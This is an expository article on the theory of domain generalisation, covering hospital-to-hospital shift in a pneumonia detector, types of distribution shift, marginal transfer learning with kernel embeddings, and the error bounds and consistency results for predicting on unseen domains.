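# Formal frameworks for generalising to new distributions: supervised learning, online games and probable domain generalisation

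## Why does prediction on a new distribution need extra assumptions?

In domain generalisation, a machine learning model is trained on labelled data from several sources, such as hospitals, patients or wildlife camera traps, and must then make predictions on data from a new source that supplied no labels. Ordinary learning theory does not cover this problem because it assumes that training and test data come from the same probability distribution. Any guarantee about the new source therefore requires an additional assumption relating it to the old ones, and much of the theory of domain generalisation is about which assumption to make and what follows from it.

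### A pneumonia detector at a third hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested neural networks on chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH, 112,120 images), Mount Sinai Hospital (42,396) and the Indiana University network (3,807). They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

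Much of the pooled network's 0.931 on the internal test came from telling the two hospital systems apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, whatever the images show, already scores 0.861. Networks can learn such a rule, since a separate network identified the correct hospital system for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from these two. Within a single hospital system, where that rule is no help, the pooled network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Indiana was therefore not an especially hard place for the network.

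To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues assembled artificial cohorts, half from each system, that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When pneumonia rates were equal at both sites, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When the rates differed tenfold, it scored higher on the internal test but not in Indiana. The evidence is limited because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, and networks trained on a single system had no significant drop there.

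Later models have the same problem. Pathology foundation models are large networks, pretrained on microscope slides, whose outputs serve as features for other classifiers. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of these models and could predict the medical centre from the features more accurately than the cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, cites a later evaluation in which Kömen and colleagues found none of 20 pathology foundation models fully robust, even after correcting for staining and batch effects.

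Distributions differ between medical sites for mundane reasons. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) lists the methods and batches of chemicals used to collect specimens, along with diet, environmental exposure and genetics. A research hospital can handle these differences by training its own model on its own patients, but a remote clinic with no data doesn't have that option.

### What the ordinary guarantee covers

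Write X for the input (a radiograph) and Y for the label (pneumonia or not). A domain is one joint distribution of X and Y, such as the images and diagnoses of one hospital; some papers say "task" or "environment". Every domain splits into two factors,

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X).$$

The first factor is the marginal distribution, which describes how often each kind of image turns up. The second is the posterior, the probability of each label given the image. The risk of a predictor f on a domain D is its expected loss there,

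$$R_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

where the loss ℓ scores a single prediction. If a wrong label costs 1 and a right one 0, the risk is simply the error rate. Pooled training puts the examples from all hospitals into one heap and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the heap. Its usual name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

The classical guarantee concerns examples that are independent and identically distributed: n separate draws from a single distribution P. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier f in the chosen class satisfies

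$$R_P(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{32}{n}\left(d \ln\frac{2en}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Here R̂(f) is the error rate on the n examples, e is the base of natural logarithms, and d is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million examples, the square root is about 0.066. The bound holds for any P. It does not guarantee a low error rate on the examples, which depends on whether the class contains a good classifier.

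The bound assumes that the training data and the new data come from the same distribution P. For pooled data, P is the mixture of the training hospitals in their training proportions. NIH supplied about 73 per cent of the images that Zech and colleagues pooled, so the bound would apply to new images in that same mix. An error rate of 5 per cent on the mix is compatible with 18 per cent at Mount Sinai, if nearly all the mistakes fall there. The bound does not cover images from Indiana, which is not part of the mix.

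### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose the training data comes from hospital A, whose scanner prints a small mark in the corner of each image, while hospital B's scanner does not. Each radiograph either shows a shadow or does not. Consider two possible worlds.

| Hospital | Image | Label in world 1 | Label in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | mark, shadow | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| A | mark, no shadow | healthy | healthy |
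| B | no mark, shadow | pneumonia | healthy |
| B | no mark, no shadow | healthy | pneumonia |

World 2 would arise if, for example, B's scanner stored its pictures as negatives. The data from hospital A are identical in the two worlds, so any learning algorithm returns the same predictor in both. On each image from B, that predictor is right in exactly one world. Its error rates at B in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so in at least one world it does no better than random guessing. A million more images from A would not change this, nor would data from a hundred more hospitals whose scanners all print the mark. Dwork and colleagues similarly argue that if all the observed populations are identical and the new one differs markedly, there is little reason to expect the lessons to transfer.

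A radiologist would probably dismiss world 2 based on knowledge of how scanners work and what pneumonia looks like. That knowledge comes from outside the data, so relying on it means making an extra assumption.

The same difficulty arises with infinitely many inputs. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a countably infinite set of inputs, a test distribution that gives every input positive probability, and any class of at least three candidate labelling rules. It proves that there is a training distribution, itself spread over infinitely many inputs, on which every learner fails: at any sample size, there is a rule in the class for which the learner's error exceeds a fixed positive level with probability at least one half. Since there are only two labels, at least two of any three rules agree at each input, so some pair of rules agrees on infinitely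 many inputs. If the training distribution covers only those inputs, the training data cannot distinguish the two rules, just as it could not distinguish worlds 1 and 2. The paper also proves that if the class is finite and the training distribution gives every input positive probability, enough data will bring the error down under any test distribution, because the training inputs will then include those on which the candidate rules differ.

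### How a new domain can differ

Researchers distinguish three kinds of difference between the training distribution and the new one. In covariate shift, the marginal P(X) changes but the posterior P(Y|X) does not. In label shift, the frequency of each label changes but the distribution of inputs within each label, P(X|Y), does not. In a change of posterior, which many papers call concept shift, the same input has different label probabilities.

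The rates in the pneumonia study suggest label shift, which *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls "prevalence shift". The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example of a change of posterior, in which doctors might have labelled hazy patches on chest X-rays as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

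These labels describe what stays fixed and need careful reading, because label shift changes the posterior too. Suppose an image is ten times as common among patients with pneumonia as among patients without it. By Bayes's rule, the probability of pneumonia given this image is 84 per cent at Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2 per cent, and 9 per cent at Indiana, where the rate is 1.0 per cent. In real hospitals, different types of shift also tend to occur together. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) lists simultaneous changes in imaging protocols, annotation practices and disease distributions among the field's open problems.

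Knowing the type of shift does not by itself solve the problem. Both worlds in the table are cases of covariate shift, because within each world every image has one fixed label and the hospitals differ only in which images they produce. Unlabelled images from B would not help either, since B's images look the same in both worlds. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies this situation, in which the learner has labelled data from one distribution and unlabelled data from another. It adds two assumptions to covariate shift, that the two input distributions are similar and that some classifier in the class has low error on both domains. If either of these two is missing, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under the remaining assumptions.

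### Domains as random draws

One widely used assumption is that the domains are themselves drawn from a probability distribution, called a meta-distribution Q. The N observed hospitals are independent draws from Q, each with a sample of labelled patients drawn from it, and the new hospital is a later draw from the same Q. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) credits this two-stage sampling model to work that Jonathan Baxter published in 1997 and 2000.

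*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) considers a learner that faces a stream of related tasks, such as recognising one handwritten character after another. The learner uses the first N tasks to choose a class of predictors that contains a good solution to most tasks from Q, then trains within that class on labelled examples of each new task. Baxter's main theorem requires enough tasks and enough examples of each. Domain generalisation keeps the same sampling model but gives the learner no labels for the new task.

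Random draws weaken the two-worlds argument but do not refute it. A kind of hospital that makes up a tenth of Q will be absent from thirty independent draws with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so any kind missing from the training data is probably rare. This does not guarantee anything about a particular clinic, and it holds only if the draws are random. The pneumonia study used three hospital systems whose data the researchers could get, not a random sample. The assumption better suits an application from Blanchard and colleagues, in which each domain is one patient's blood sample, made up of many cells that an expert has sorted by type. A clinical laboratory sees dozens of such cases a day.

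### The average hospital and the worst one

A predictor has one risk for each domain, and to compare predictors one has to boil these numbers down to a single figure. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set out the two standard choices. The average-case objective minimises the mean risk over domains,

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{D\sim Q}\,[R_D(f)],$$

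and the worst-case objective minimises the largest risk over the set 𝒟 of all possible domains,

$$\min_f \; \max_{D\in\mathcal{D}} R_D(f).$$

Pooled training is a rough approximation of the average-case objective because it weights hospitals by how many images they supply rather than by their probability under Q.

The average risk does not show how the risk is spread across domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that a mean error of 0.25 can come from a predictor that makes no mistakes on three quarters of the domains and gets every case wrong on the rest.

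The worst-case objective does not account for how likely each domain is. Suppose one predictor errs on 5 per cent of patients in ninety-nine hospitals and on 50 per cent in a hundredth, while a second errs on 40 per cent in all of them. The second is better by the worst-case objective, although the first is far more accurate in ninety-nine of the hundred hospitals. The contents of 𝒟 also matter. If 𝒟 includes hospital B from both worlds of the table, no predictor has a maximum error below one half, which tossing a coin already achieves. Eastwood and colleagues therefore call the worst-case problem impossible to solve without restrictions on how the domains may differ.

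The three frameworks below make different assumptions about how new domains relate to old ones, and they give the learner different information. Blanchard and colleagues assume that every domain is drawn from one meta-distribution and that a domain's marginal carries information about its posterior. They therefore let the learner see unlabelled inputs from the new hospital and make the marginal part of an extended input. In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) have an adversary build each test distribution by reweighting a fixed set of domains. The learner gets feedback after each round and is judged by regret, its total loss compared with that of the best single predictor in hindsight. Eastwood and colleagues also draw old and new domains from one meta-distribution, but their learner sees only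 the training domains. It tries to minimise a quantile of risk, the level that the risk stays below on a chosen share of domains.

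## How can a new distribution become part of a supervised learning input?

A new domain may supply inputs without labels, such as a clinic's archive of undiagnosed radiographs or the tens of thousands of unsorted cells in a patient's blood sample. These inputs reveal the domain's marginal distribution, which may carry information about the prediction rule that suits the domain. In 2011, Blanchard, Lee and Scott's *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* proposed making the marginal a feature of every example. The predictor takes an extended input, which pairs a domain's marginal P with a single point x from that domain, and returns a prediction f(P, x). Learning a predictor on such pairs is called marginal transfer learning.

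The extra feature is the marginal distribution P of a hospital's inputs, rather than the hospital's name. Training on thirty named hospitals gives no information about a thirty-first name, but the thirty-first hospital's inputs can resemble those of some of the thirty. For a fixed P, the function f(P, x) is an ordinary rule for classifying x, so training in effect produces a map from marginals to classifiers. Applying this map to a new hospital's unlabelled inputs gives a classifier without retraining.

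### A threshold that moves with the domain

Suppose every domain produces a single measurement X, normally distributed with mean m and variance 1, and the label is 1 when X exceeds m and 0 otherwise. The mean m differs between domains and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 9. For example, X could be the reading from a laboratory instrument whose zero point varies from site to site.

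Pooled training uses X alone. Across all domains, a measurement of 3 has label 1 with a probability of only 62 per cent, because m may well be above 3. A positive measurement is still more likely to have label 1, and a negative one label 0, so the best pooled rule sets its threshold at 0 and predicts 1 when X is positive. To find its error rate, we can write X = m + Z, where Z is standard normal. The label is 1 when Z is positive, so the rule errs when X and Z have opposite signs. For two jointly normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ, this happens with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Here ρ is 1/√10, so the error rate is 39.8 per cent. More pooled data would not lower it, because no other function of X does better.

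If m is known, the rule "X exceeds m" makes no errors. If m is unknown but we have 25 unlabelled measurements from the domain, their average estimates m with a standard deviation of 0.2. A rule that compares a new measurement with this average errs on 6.3 per cent of points, by the same calculation with ρ = 1/√1.04. A hundred unlabelled measurements reduce the error to 3.2 per cent.

The rule "x exceeds the mean of P" is a fixed function of the extended input that works in every domain, although no fixed function of x alone does. A learner still has to discover the rule from labelled training domains.

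### From two random draws to one supervised risk

The derivation starts from the average-case objective, with the marginal added to the predictor's input. A domain D comes from the meta-distribution Q, a labelled point (X, Y) comes from D, and the predictor's risk is

$$R_\infty(f) = \mathbb{E}_{D\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(P,X),Y)].$$

In the 2021 journal version of their work, Blanchard and colleagues call this the idealised risk because it assumes that the predictor receives the exact marginal P, as if the new domain had supplied infinitely many unlabelled points. The subscript ∞ denotes this assumption.

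A domain consists of a marginal P and a posterior. With two labels, the posterior amounts to a function η(x), the probability of label 1 at the input x. Drawing a domain from Q is therefore the same as drawing P from a law for marginals and then drawing η from a law for posteriors that may depend on P. Writing out all four draws gives

$$R_\infty(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta\mid P}\;\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim \eta(X)}\,[\ell(f(P,X),Y)].$$

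The point X depends on the marginal but not on the posterior. Once P is fixed, it makes no difference whether η or X comes first, and the two middle expectations can change places:

$$R_\infty(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta\mid P}\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim \eta(X)}\,[\ell(f(P,X),Y)].$$

The first two expectations now generate the extended input (P, X). The other two generate its label, which equals 1 with the averaged probability

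$$\bar\eta(P,x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\eta(x)\mid P].$$

If X̃ denotes the extended input, the whole expression shrinks to

$$R_\infty(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(\tilde X,Y)}\,[\ell(f(\tilde X),Y)],$$

which is the risk of an ordinary supervised learning problem with X̃ as the input. Two levels of randomness have become one, and standard facts about supervised risk carry over. Under the 0/1 loss, for example, the best predictor chooses label 1 wherever η̄ exceeds one half, and choosing the wrong side costs an extra |2η̄ − 1| at that input.

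The averaging in η̄ can increase error. Suppose that among hospitals with a certain marginal, two thirds have a pneumonia probability of 0.9 for a given image and one third have a probability of 0.3. Then η̄ is 0.7, and the best predictor predicts pneumonia at all of them, with an error rate of 30 per cent on that image. A predictor that used each hospital's own posterior would have an error rate of about 17 per cent. This gap disappears if the posterior is a function of the marginal, as in the moving-threshold example, but the reduction does not require that.

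The algebra also works when the extra feature is not the marginal. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lets the feature be any metadata about the domain that is known at test time. The marginal is one choice that is often feasible, and for a hospital, the scanner model might be another.

### Half a million cells from thirty donors

The ordinary guarantee would apply directly if every training example came from its own newly drawn domain, but real training data rarely has this form. One data set that Blanchard and colleagues use contains cell measurements from 30 blood donors, with between 18,641 and 59,411 cells each. That makes more than half a million extended inputs but only 30 marginals. The examples are not independent, because all the cells from one donor share the same P and the same posterior. Treating them as half a million independent examples would greatly overstate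 how much we can learn from them about how the right rule changes with the marginal.

The learner also never observes P, only the empirical marginal P̂, which gives equal weight to each input collected from the domain. Every cell therefore affects the first component of every other example from the same donor. When the data sets differ in size, the examples are not identically distributed, because an empirical marginal from 59,411 cells is less noisy than one from 18,641. If all the data sets were the same size, the pairs (P̂, X) would share a distribution, but it would differ from the distribution of (P, X), on which the idealised risk depends. In the moving-threshold example with 25 unlabelled points, this mismatch alone raises the error rate from zero to 6 per cent.

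Blanchard and colleagues pointed out in their 2017 preprint that, for these reasons, the learning task differs from standard supervised learning even though the risks match. The reduction identifies what the learner should minimise, but a separate proof is needed to show how well it can do so with a finite set of domains.

### How the algorithm compares distributions

A learning algorithm for extended inputs needs a way to measure how similar two distributions are. Blanchard and colleagues build this measure from kernels. A kernel k(x, x′) is a similarity score for two inputs that equals the inner product of their feature vectors, which may have infinitely many coordinates. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), is the usual example. Each kernel defines a space of functions that are linear in the feature vector, and a norm on that space that is large for functions that change abruptly.

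To represent a distribution, the algorithm averages the feature vectors of its points. The result is the kernel mean embedding,

$$\Psi(P) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\,[k'(X,\cdot)], \qquad \Psi(\hat P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} k'(X_j,\cdot),$$

where k′(x, ·) is the feature vector of x under a kernel k′. If the feature vector of x is just x, the embedding is the mean of the distribution, which is all that the moving threshold needs. Other problems need more. Blanchard and colleagues constructed one in which each domain is an ellipse around the same centre, and its rotation determines the labels. Every domain then has the same mean, so the embedding must at least capture how the coordinates vary together. With a Gaussian k′ on a closed and bounded set of inputs, the embedding preserves everything, in the sense that two different distributions never have the same one.

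A linear function of the embedding Ψ(P), the usual choice in kernel methods, cannot represent many useful properties of a distribution, such as its variance. This is because the embedding is itself linear in the distribution, so an equal mixture of two domains has an embedding halfway between theirs. Any linear function of Ψ(P) is the average of some function h(X) over the domain, and its value on an equal mixture is halfway between its values on the two components. Variance does not behave this way: an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −3 and 3 and variance 1 has variance 10, whereas a linear function would give 1. Richer features don't help, because an average is linear in the distribution whatever the features are.

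Blanchard and colleagues therefore apply a second, nonlinear kernel to the embeddings. The Gaussian version is

$$k_P(P,P') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Psi(P)-\Psi(P')\|^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

where the width s determines how quickly similarity falls off. Computing it requires only averages of k′ over pairs of points, within each data set and between the two. For the moving threshold, with a k′ of width 1 and s = 0.5, two domains whose means are 1 apart have similarity 0.70 and two whose means are 3 apart have similarity 0.17.

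The kernel on extended inputs is a product,

$$k\big((P,x),(P',x')\big) = k_P(P,P')\;k_X(x,x'),$$

with k_X an ordinary kernel on points. Two examples count as similar only if the points are alike and so are the domains that they come from.

### Training and prediction

Domain i supplies n_i labelled points (X_ij, Y_ij). Write R̂_i(f) for the average loss of f on these points, with the domain's empirical marginal P̂_i as the first part of each extended input. The algorithm minimises the mean of these averages plus a penalty for complexity:

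$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f}\;\left\{\frac{\hat R_1(f)+\dots+\hat R_N(f)}{N} + \lambda\|f\|^2\right\}.$$

The norm is that of the product kernel's function space, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaging the loss within each domain before averaging across domains gives every domain the same weight, however many points it has. With labels −1 and 1 and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − Yf), the problem is a support vector machine in which an error's weight depends on its domain, and existing software can solve it.

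The solution is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. In a new domain with empirical marginal P̂, the prediction at x is

$$\hat f(\hat P,x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_P(\hat P_i,\hat P)\;g_i(x), \qquad g_i(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} a_{ij}\,k_X(X_{ij},x),$$

where training fixes the numbers a_ij. Each training domain contributes one function g_i, and the new domain's classifier is a blend of these functions. The unlabelled inputs affect only the proportions of the blend: a training hospital whose images resemble those of the new one has a larger share.

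Several older methods differ from this one only in how they compare domains. If k_P equals 1 for identical marginals and a constant τ, between 0 and 1, for different ones, the product kernel is the sum of a part common to all domains, with weight τ, and a part specific to each domain, with weight 1 − τ.

| Value of τ | What training does | Prediction in a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fits a separate predictor in each domain | Always 0, so no prediction at all |
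| Between 0 and 1 | Multi-task learning: a shared predictor plus a correction for each training domain | The same function in every new domain |
| 1 | Pooled training, with equal weight for each domain | The pooled predictor |

For every value of τ, a new domain has the same similarity to all the training domains, so the content of its unlabelled data has no effect. Multi-task learning aims to predict well on the training domains, and Blanchard and colleagues found that it always did worse than pooling on new domains. Marginal transfer learning adds a similarity that varies with the distance between marginals.

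Solving the support vector machine with exact similarities takes a number of steps that grows at least with the square of the total number of examples, and the table of similarities for the 30 blood donors would have more than 300 billion entries. For Gaussian kernels, Blanchard and colleagues approximate the similarities with random Fourier features, which are cosines and sines of the input at randomly drawn frequencies. They average such features over a domain's points to get a finite vector for P̂, attach the point x with suitable scaling, and take random cosines and sines of the combined vector. A linear method can then process the result in time proportional to the number of examples. They show that the approximate similarities converge to the exact ones as the number of frequencies grows, but they do not bound the error of the predictor trained on them.

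### What more domains buy and more points do not

The error bound for the exact algorithm concerns all functions f whose norm is at most some number r. It limits the gap between the average training loss R̂(f) and the idealised risk, for all these functions at once. In its general form it contains constants for the loss and the kernels. With the hinge loss, Gaussian kernels with a maximum of 1, a width s for the kernel on embeddings, and n points in each of N domains, the 2021 theorem becomes

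$$\big|\hat R(f)-R_\infty(f)\big| \;\le\; \frac{(1+r)\left(2+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}\right)}{\sqrt N} \;+\; \frac{2r}{s\sqrt n},$$

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The term with √N comes from treating a whole data set as a single observation. For a given predictor, the average loss on one donor's cells is one number. The N donors are independent, so these N numbers are independent and the standard theory applies to their average. This step is valid however the cells of one donor depend on each other, and it would also be valid if a hospital's data included several radiographs of one patient.

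The term with √n accounts for the error from using P̂ in place of P. The embedding of P̂ is an average of n feature vectors, and its expected distance from the embedding of P is at most 2/√n. The second kernel multiplies this distance by at most 1/s, and a function of norm r multiplies it by at most another factor of r.

With r = 1, s = 1, δ = 0.05 and 30 domains of 20,000 points each, the domain term is about 1.36 and the point term about 0.014. Infinitely many points per domain would remove only the point term. The guarantee is empty at this size because the domain term alone exceeds 1, the hinge loss of a function that equals zero everywhere. Reducing the domain term to 0.1 would take nearly 5,600 domains, while 400 points per domain are enough to do the same for the point term. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors can be much smaller. The asymmetry arises because even perfect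 knowledge of 30 domains is only a sample of 30 from Q, not because the proof is loose.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude from this that when a data set has far more points per domain than domains, one can keep a random subset of roughly N points from each domain and the bound hardly changes. Their blood-cell experiment fits this pattern, though the effects are small. With 20 training donors, increasing the number of cells per donor from 1,024 to 16,384 lowered the error rate only from 8.70 to 8.63 per cent. With 16,384 cells per donor, increasing the number of donors from 5 to 20 lowered it from 9.05 to 8.63 per cent.

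The original 2011 bound was weaker. It required a bounded loss, which excludes the hinge loss, and its point term included log N, so the error vanished only if the number of points per domain grew with the number of domains. In the 2021 version, the two numbers can grow at any relative rate.

### Convergence to the best possible predictor

An error bound for functions of limited norm can hold even if all of them predict poorly. The consistency theorem addresses this by letting the permitted norm grow with the amount of data. An algorithm is universally consistent if its risk converges to the lowest risk any predictor can achieve, whatever distribution generates the data. Here a predictor can be any function of the extended input, and the data-generating distribution is Q.

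The theorem requires a loss that changes at a bounded rate with the prediction and is bounded when the prediction is 0, such as the hinge or logistic loss. The inputs must lie in a compact set, which for ordinary numerical data means a closed and bounded one. The kernels must be bounded and universal, meaning that functions in their spaces can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Gaussian kernels qualify, and Blanchard and colleagues prove that the product kernel is then also universal on extended inputs. The kernel on embeddings must be nonlinear because a linear one could not approximate a function such as the variance. The penalty λ must shrink to zero as N grows, but slowly enough that λN/ln N goes to infinity. A penalty of 1/√N satisfies both conditions.

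Under these conditions only the number of domains has to grow. Each domain can keep supplying 25 points, provided that the new domains used to judge the predictor also supply 25 unlabelled points. In the moving-threshold example, with the inputs cut off at a large value to keep them bounded, the error rate would settle at about 6 per cent. Reaching the idealised optimum of zero requires the number of points per domain to go to infinity as well. With equal-sized data sets and a Gaussian kernel on the embeddings, λ must then shrink slowly enough that λ times the smaller of N and n still goes to infinity.

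A theorem that holds for every Q is consistent with the two-worlds argument, because it still assumes that new domains are independent draws from the same Q as the old ones. It also guarantees only the lowest average risk over domains that the extended input allows, and that risk can be high. In the worst case, the posterior is independent of the marginal, and even the ideal predictor does no better than pooling.

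### Learning the map from marginals to predictors directly

Universal consistency does not guarantee any rate of convergence. The error bound does not give a rate either, because it does not limit the gap between the best function of norm r and the best function overall. Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and Zellinger (2023) knew of no domain generalisation algorithm with a proven rate of convergence to the idealised optimum, and in *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* they proposed one that has such a rate under stronger assumptions.

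The method uses the squared loss and works in two stages. It first fits a separate regression function to each training domain's labelled points. It then treats the N domains as N examples of a new regression problem, in which the input is a domain's mean embedding and the output is its fitted function. The solution is an operator G that maps embeddings to predictors. To get a predictor for a new domain, one computes the mean embedding of its unlabelled inputs and applies G.

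The separate first stage has the advantage that each domain can have its own kernel. In the algorithm of Blanchard and colleagues, the predictors for all domains lie in the function space of a single kernel, k_X. If the right rule is smooth at one hospital and jagged at another, that kernel has to accommodate both.

To obtain a rate, Holzleitner and colleagues assume that the true regression function of a domain is the sum of two parts, up to random noise: a function of x that is the same for every domain, and a linear operator applied to the domain's embedding. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess over the lowest possible idealised risk is then at most

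$$\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{\delta^{2}}\;O\!\left(N^{-\frac{1}{1+p}}\right)\left(O\!\left(n^{-\frac{1}{1+q}}\right)+O(1)\right),$$

where p and q lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the kernels. The rate in the number of domains is therefore somewhere between 1/√N and 1/N. More points per domain can shrink one part of the last bracket but not the O(1) beside it, so here again points are no substitute for domains.

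The bound also has a large leading factor, about 1,750 for δ = 0.05, before counting the unstated constants. The linearity assumption is restrictive too. It implies that if one hospital's inputs are an equal mixture of two others' inputs, its regression function must be the average of theirs, apart from noise. This fails if, for example, labels always depend on whether x exceeds the domain's mean. A domain that mixes inputs centred at −3 and 3 in equal parts then has its threshold at 0, whereas the average of the two component rules is one half everywhere between −3 and 3. The same limitation led Blanchard and colleagues to put a nonlinear kernel on the embeddings. Holzleitner and colleagues present the linear operator as a first step and suggest nonlinear ones for later work.

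### More than two classes

The theory of Blanchard and colleagues covers two-class problems and regression. *A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization* (Deshmukh, Lei and colleagues, 2019) extended the algorithm to any number of classes. One application involves small satellites launched together, where ground antennas pick up radio signals but cannot identify which satellite sent them. Each launch is a domain and each satellite is a class. Simulated launches provide the labelled training data.

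The extended predictor returns one score per class, each a function of the marginal and the point, built with the same product kernel. How the error bound grows with the number of classes J depends on the loss. The multinomial logistic loss, standard in neural network training, and the Crammer–Singer loss, which penalises only the highest-scoring wrong class, change by no more than a fixed multiple of the largest change in any score. For these losses, the bound depends on J only through a power of log J. With 100 training domains, going from 2 classes to 1,000 makes the term containing J about three times as large. Losses that add up a penalty for every class, such as the Weston–Watkins loss, multiply the whole bound by a further factor of J.

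This matches the best known dependence on the number of classes in ordinary supervised learning, so extending the inputs does not worsen that dependence. The bound is still of little use for choosing a sample size, because the term that shrinks with the number of domains has a constant factor of 54, and the term for points per domain contains the logarithm of N, as in the 2011 analysis.

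## When does unlabelled data reveal how a new domain should be labelled?

The lowest risk that marginal transfer learning can reach depends on how much can be inferred about a domain's posterior from its marginal. The unlabelled inputs may not help at all, or they may help as much as full knowledge of the domain would.

### When the marginal determines the posterior

Lemma 1 in the 2021 paper by Blanchard and colleagues covers the best case. Let R*_D be the Bayes risk of a domain D, the lowest risk that any function of x can reach there, even one designed with full knowledge of D. Suppose that some fixed map F turns marginals into posteriors, so that in almost every domain drawn from Q the posterior is F(P). "Almost every" allows exceptions with total probability zero. If f* minimises the idealised risk, then

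$$R_D\big(f^*(P,\cdot)\big) = R^*_D \ \text{ for almost every } D, \qquad R_\infty(f^*) = \mathbb{E}_{D\sim Q}\,[R^*_D].$$

The proof first shows that no predictor has an idealised risk below the average Bayes risk. Once P is fixed, f(P, ·) is an ordinary function of x, so its risk in D is at least R*_D. Averaging over domains gives the bound.

Some predictor reaches this bound. Given a marginal P, F(P) is a posterior, and the two together specify a joint distribution, which has a best classifier g_P. Let f(P, x) = g_P(x). In almost every domain the true posterior is F(P), so g_P is the best classifier for that domain, and the average risk of f equals the average Bayes risk.

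Since f* is a minimiser, its average risk also equals the average Bayes risk. Its risk in each domain is at least the Bayes risk there, so the two are equal in almost every domain.

The lemma strengthens an average-case guarantee. A predictor with low average risk can normally still do very badly in a few domains, but here the predictor with the lowest average risk is also the best possible one in almost every domain. The learner doesn't need to know F, only that such a map exists. The Bayes risk may still be high if the labels are noisy.

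Blanchard and colleagues observe that their blood-cell application implicitly relies on such a map. A pathologist separates the cell types by drawing lines and polygons on unlabelled scatter plots of the measurements, so the labels are a function of the marginal, apart from differences between experts.

### When the marginal reveals nothing

Now suppose there are two kinds of clinic, equally common under Q, that see exactly the same mix of radiographs. One kind records pneumonia as 1 and healthy as 0, and the other does the reverse. Every image has a definite diagnosis.

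Any predictor f(P, x) receives the same P and the same x at both kinds of clinic, so it gives the same answers at both. If its error rate at one kind is r, its error rate at the other is 1 − r, so its average error rate is exactly one half, the same as random guessing.

This case is worse than the two-worlds example of the scanner marks, where the learner had no labels from hospital B. Here, even if the learner has trained on thousands of labelled clinics of both kinds and knows Q perfectly, it cannot tell which kind the new clinic is from any number of unlabelled images, though it could from a single labelled one.

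### Between the two extremes

Most applications probably lie somewhere between. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* compares three quantities: the lowest risk for a predictor that sees only x, the lowest for one that also sees some information about the domain, and the lowest for one that knows the domain completely. When the information is the marginal, call them R_pool, R_ext and R_full. Extra information never raises the lowest achievable risk, so

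$$R_{\text{pool}} \ge R_{\text{ext}} \ge R_{\text{full}}.$$

All three differ if we modify the moving-threshold example, in which the label is 1 when X exceeds the domain's mean, so that a random tenth of the domains have their labels reversed. The best pooled rule then errs on 41.8 per cent of points. The rule "X exceeds the mean" errs on 10 per cent, all in the reversed domains, because the marginal reveals the threshold but not whether the labels are reversed. A predictor given each domain's labelling rule would make no errors.

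The paper also bounds the size of the gaps. Let γ be the margin, the difference between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels, given x and the marginal. Under the 0/1 loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_{\text{ext}}\}\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{ext}} \;\le\; \Pr\big(f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_{\text{ext}}\big),$$

where f_pool and f_ext are the best predictors without and with the marginal. In the example the two disagree on 39.8 per cent of points and the margin is always 0.8, so the lower bound is 31.8 percentage points, which is the actual gap. With two labels the lower bound is always exact, because choosing the less likely label costs precisely the margin.

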